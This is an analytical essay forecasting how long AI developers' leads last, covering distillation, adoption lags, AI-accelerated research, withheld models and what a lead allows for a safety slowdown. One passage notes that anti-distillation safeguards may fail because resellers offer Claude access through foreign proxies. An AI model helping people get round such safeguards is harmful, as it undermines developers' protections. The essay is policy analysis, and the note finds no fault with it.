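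A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months of the 13-month lead if all doublings count equally. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose a little over three months of that lead. This estimate assumes that the relationship between computing power and progress stays the same, and nobody has tested that at a ratio of eight.

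Another possible explanation for the short lag is that Chinese developers use their computing power more efficiently. A ChinaTalk essay casts doubt on this, citing Ho's argument that there is little reason to expect developers with less computing power to find software innovations faster than those with more. The essay also suggests that followers benefit from trailing in ways beyond distillation. For example, training data and practice environments that leading companies buy at a premium often become far cheaper within months, so a follower that waits can spend the savings elsewhere.

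Lambert is less sure that distillation still matters much, because late-stage training now depends more on a model's own trial and error than on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation cuts the lead by about half and the safeguards hold, the lag should grow from seven months toward 13, but it should barely change if Lambert's doubts are right. The safeguards may not hold, because Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model's actions in coding tasks stay visible even when its reasoning doesn't.

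### A stream of new methods

A developer can stay ahead even if rivals soon copy each of its methods, as long as it keeps finding new ones. Suppose it finds a useful method every two months and rivals take seven months to copy each one. It will then have, on average, 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 methods that rivals lack. If outsiders don't notice the methods, copying takes about fifteen months by the earlier estimate, and the average rises to about 7.5.

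The leader's advantage is the combined value of the methods its rivals haven't yet copied, so it lasts only while the leader keeps finding new ones. If the leader found nothing new for seven months, its rivals would have copied all its methods, even if they copied no faster. If it found methods twice as often, its advantage would double with no change in adoption lags. Methods can also be replaced quickly. DeepSeek had replaced its own sparse attention before most of its rivals had shipped the original version.

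Some new methods replace old ones, so their values don't simply add up. Rivals also invent things that the leader lacks. Both make the leader's real advantage smaller than calculated here.

### When AI speeds up the leader's research

A leader could also use its best model to do research, which would raise its pace without necessarily raising anyone else's. The effect on its lead depends on whether the follower can keep up. The table shows where both developers stand one year after the leader doubles its pace from 15 to 30 points a year, if the follower starts four months behind.

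| One year later | Follower keeps its four-month lag | Follower stays at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 10 | 20 |
| Backward-looking gap | 4 months | 8 months |
| Forward-looking gap, if both paces continue | 4 months | 16 months |

In the right-hand column, analysts would report a backward-looking lag of eight months, but the follower would need 16 months to reach the leader's current score.

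In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call to slow down, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work an AI leads is a poor measure of speed if people still have to check the results or wait for computing power.

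Public scores don't show a doubling either. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. A change that began in the summer would barely show in that trend, which also excludes models that companies use only internally.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. The distinction matters for forecasting leads because researchers could become twice as productive while progress sped up much less.

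The near-doubling of 2024 didn't permanently widen closed developers' lead. Its main source was probably the reasoning method that OpenAI introduced with o1, which DeepSeek copied within months. Research done by an unreleased model is harder to copy because rivals can't use or distil the model, but they may have similar models of their own. Amodei writes that the same thing is starting to happen across the industry, and if several companies speed up together, none gains much on the others.

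### Release dates hide part of the lead

The figures so far mostly use release dates, but a company can use a model long before it sells it. The lag between finished models is

internal lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

ChinaTalk's essay adds two months, the author's own estimate, to the seven-month Chinese lag because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic held back Fable 5 for 114 days, or 3.7 months. By that figure, two months is about right if Chinese developers hold back their models for about 1.7 months, and too low if they hold them back for less.

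When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix software flaws, ahead of its public release, and Anthropic's own staff must have had it earlier still. A forecaster could measure Anthropic's lead from internal use, the restricted preview or the public release. Internal use is the right starting point for estimating how much the model helped Anthropic's own research, and the restricted preview for estimating its effects on security. Rivals who want to distil the model generally have to wait for wider access.

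The restricted model seems to have had large effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but it doesn't show which model found them.

The list of leaders leaves out Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's data includes an entry for an early version of the model, but no score. With scaling01's estimate of 161, GPT-5.4 Pro would have lost first place on 7 April, after 33 days instead of 49, and OpenAI's next record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, would never have led. At 158, the low end of the estimate's range, Mythos Preview would have led for 16 days. On these estimates, Anthropic, which has no leading model in the table above, was either briefly ahead or well ahead that spring.

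Other models are missing from the index for similar reasons. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score. It warns that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the gap.

Release dates can misstate a developer's lead when companies hold models back. Moonshot sells a stronger version of Kimi K3.1 Pro than the one people can download, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 before releasing its weights. Measuring from the release of the weights makes both companies look further behind than they are. If Anthropic's November pause on general releases lasts, open models will approach its best public model, and a forecaster who relied on release dates would record a shrinking lead even though Anthropic's internal lead may have stayed the same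 or grown.

### Do leads erode or compound?

Kyle Dotterrer, an officer at the Army Cyber Institute, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a developer's lead in AI erodes. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can control enriched uranium. They can't control AI chips as tightly, and researchers publish their methods in detail, so he expects rivals to copy breakthroughs within months or even weeks. He concludes that the advantage goes to whoever has the chips and the skilled people and puts new models to use fastest.

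His evidence is strongest for published methods. He cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that open models lag by three months on average, which is shorter than most later estimates. He also points to the variants of Meta's Llama that appeared within weeks of its leak. Neither example shows that rivals can copy an unpublished method that quickly.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* presents the opposite possibility while conceding that every commanding technological lead so far has eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Its central point is that rivals can catch up in capability without catching up in income. The author models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capabilities, in deployment and in computing infrastructure, and describes three ways for an early lead to grow:

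- Better AI speeds up AI research, so the leader's pace keeps rising.
- Wide deployment produces data that improves the models, which leads to wider deployment.
- Income from AI pays for more computing power, which produces better models and more income. This can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely.

The author ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted an advantage as decisive when the leader's income was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the runs produced a decisive advantage, depending partly on how long the initial advantage lasted. Of these, 96% involved AI speeding up its own progress. Another 82 runs produced one through accumulating infrastructure and deployment alone, almost always by reinvesting income in computing power. The median time to a decisive advantage was about ten years when AI sped up its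 own progress and 14.5 years through accumulation alone.

Each percentage is the share of the author's chosen combinations that led to a decisive advantage, so a different choice would give a different share. The percentages aren't probabilities, and the author says the results are not calibrated forecasts. The model has only two sides, so it can't represent three closed companies passing one another every few weeks. I think the third route is the most useful part, because it explains how a leader could win even if adoption lags fell to zero.

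Computing power could also spread, which would help erode a developer's lead. Dotterrer notes that in December 2025 the White House allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters mainly used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States. But China still has far to go, given the 16-fold difference that ChinaTalk's essay reports, and reinvested income could widen that difference.

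How well an intervention limits a growing lead depends on what is driving the lead. One simulated intervention reduced the leader's progress and its capacity to expand once its income was five times the follower's. It prevented a decisive advantage in over 90% of runs where accumulation drove the lead, but in only 12% of runs where the lead came from AI speeding up its own progress. Weaker measures worked better than stronger ones if they came earlier.

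Two years of lag data are not enough to show whether a developer's lead erodes or compounds over ten years. Since 2025 the lag has stayed within about four to ten months, which fits neither steady erosion nor compounding. The clearest early sign of compounding would be a backward-looking gap that lengthened over several releases while the leader's pace rose. Lambert considers it by far the most likely that the best open models will stay six to nine months behind. He thinks they would need a fundamental innovation to win, such as training that costs a hundred times less.

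### What an assumed lead decides

The formula has a useful consequence for anyone who wants to slow down. Suppose a leader cuts its pace from g to r points a month while a follower, L months behind, continues at g without needing the leader's help. The gap closes after

T = gL / (g − r)

months. Over that time the leader falls behind its original schedule by T × (g − r) / g months, which is exactly L. The leader can stop completely or slow down slightly, but the extra time it gains before the follower draws level is the same as its lag. With a seven-month lag, halving its pace would let it stay ahead for 14 months, during which it would make the progress it would otherwise have made in seven.

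Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the previous version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore makes some commitments conditional on what competitors do. For example, it promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

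The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. The lead must be over all competitors, including OpenAI and Google, and on the public record such leads are short. They typically last seven weeks, which is all the time a company would gain by using its whole lead for safety. No released Anthropic model led the ECI at any time between September 2024 and June 2026. Evidence of a lead is also hard to get, because Anthropic would have to know what its rivals had built but not released.

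Under a separate commitment, if every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that its models are safe, Anthropic would match them, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. An April revision states that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

Amodei's call in September depends mainly on a different lead, the United States' lead over China. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if companies used it to make models safer. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he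 supports a slowdown on the condition that it does not let China overtake the United States. He also wants tighter limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft and distillation.

If Chinese developers would keep their pace without American models to learn from, American developers could take about seven extra months before losing their lead, or nine if the ChinaTalk essay is right about unreleased models. If Chinese developers depend on American progress as much as the same essay estimates, a slowdown would slow them too, and the limit would be closer to the 13 or 14 months by which they would trail on their own. American developers could then take an extra year without China's agreement, but not two.

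| If the United States slows down and China doesn't agree to | Extra time before China draws level |
|---|---|
| China's progress is independent, counting from release dates | About 7 months |
| China's progress is independent, counting unreleased models | About 9 months |
| China loses everything it gains by following | About 13 to 14 months |

ChinaTalk's essay reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases should shrink it less. If American companies held each model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the balance might not change much. But such delays wouldn't slow the companies' internal progress, so they wouldn't address Amodei's worry that capabilities are outrunning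 control.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies to Amodei by asking, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" This matters because the seven-month figure averages over many skills. A slowdown would use up the lead sooner on agentic coding, where China is closest according to ChinaTalk. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so the time available for a slowdown may be shortest in the field that prompted Amodei to propose one.
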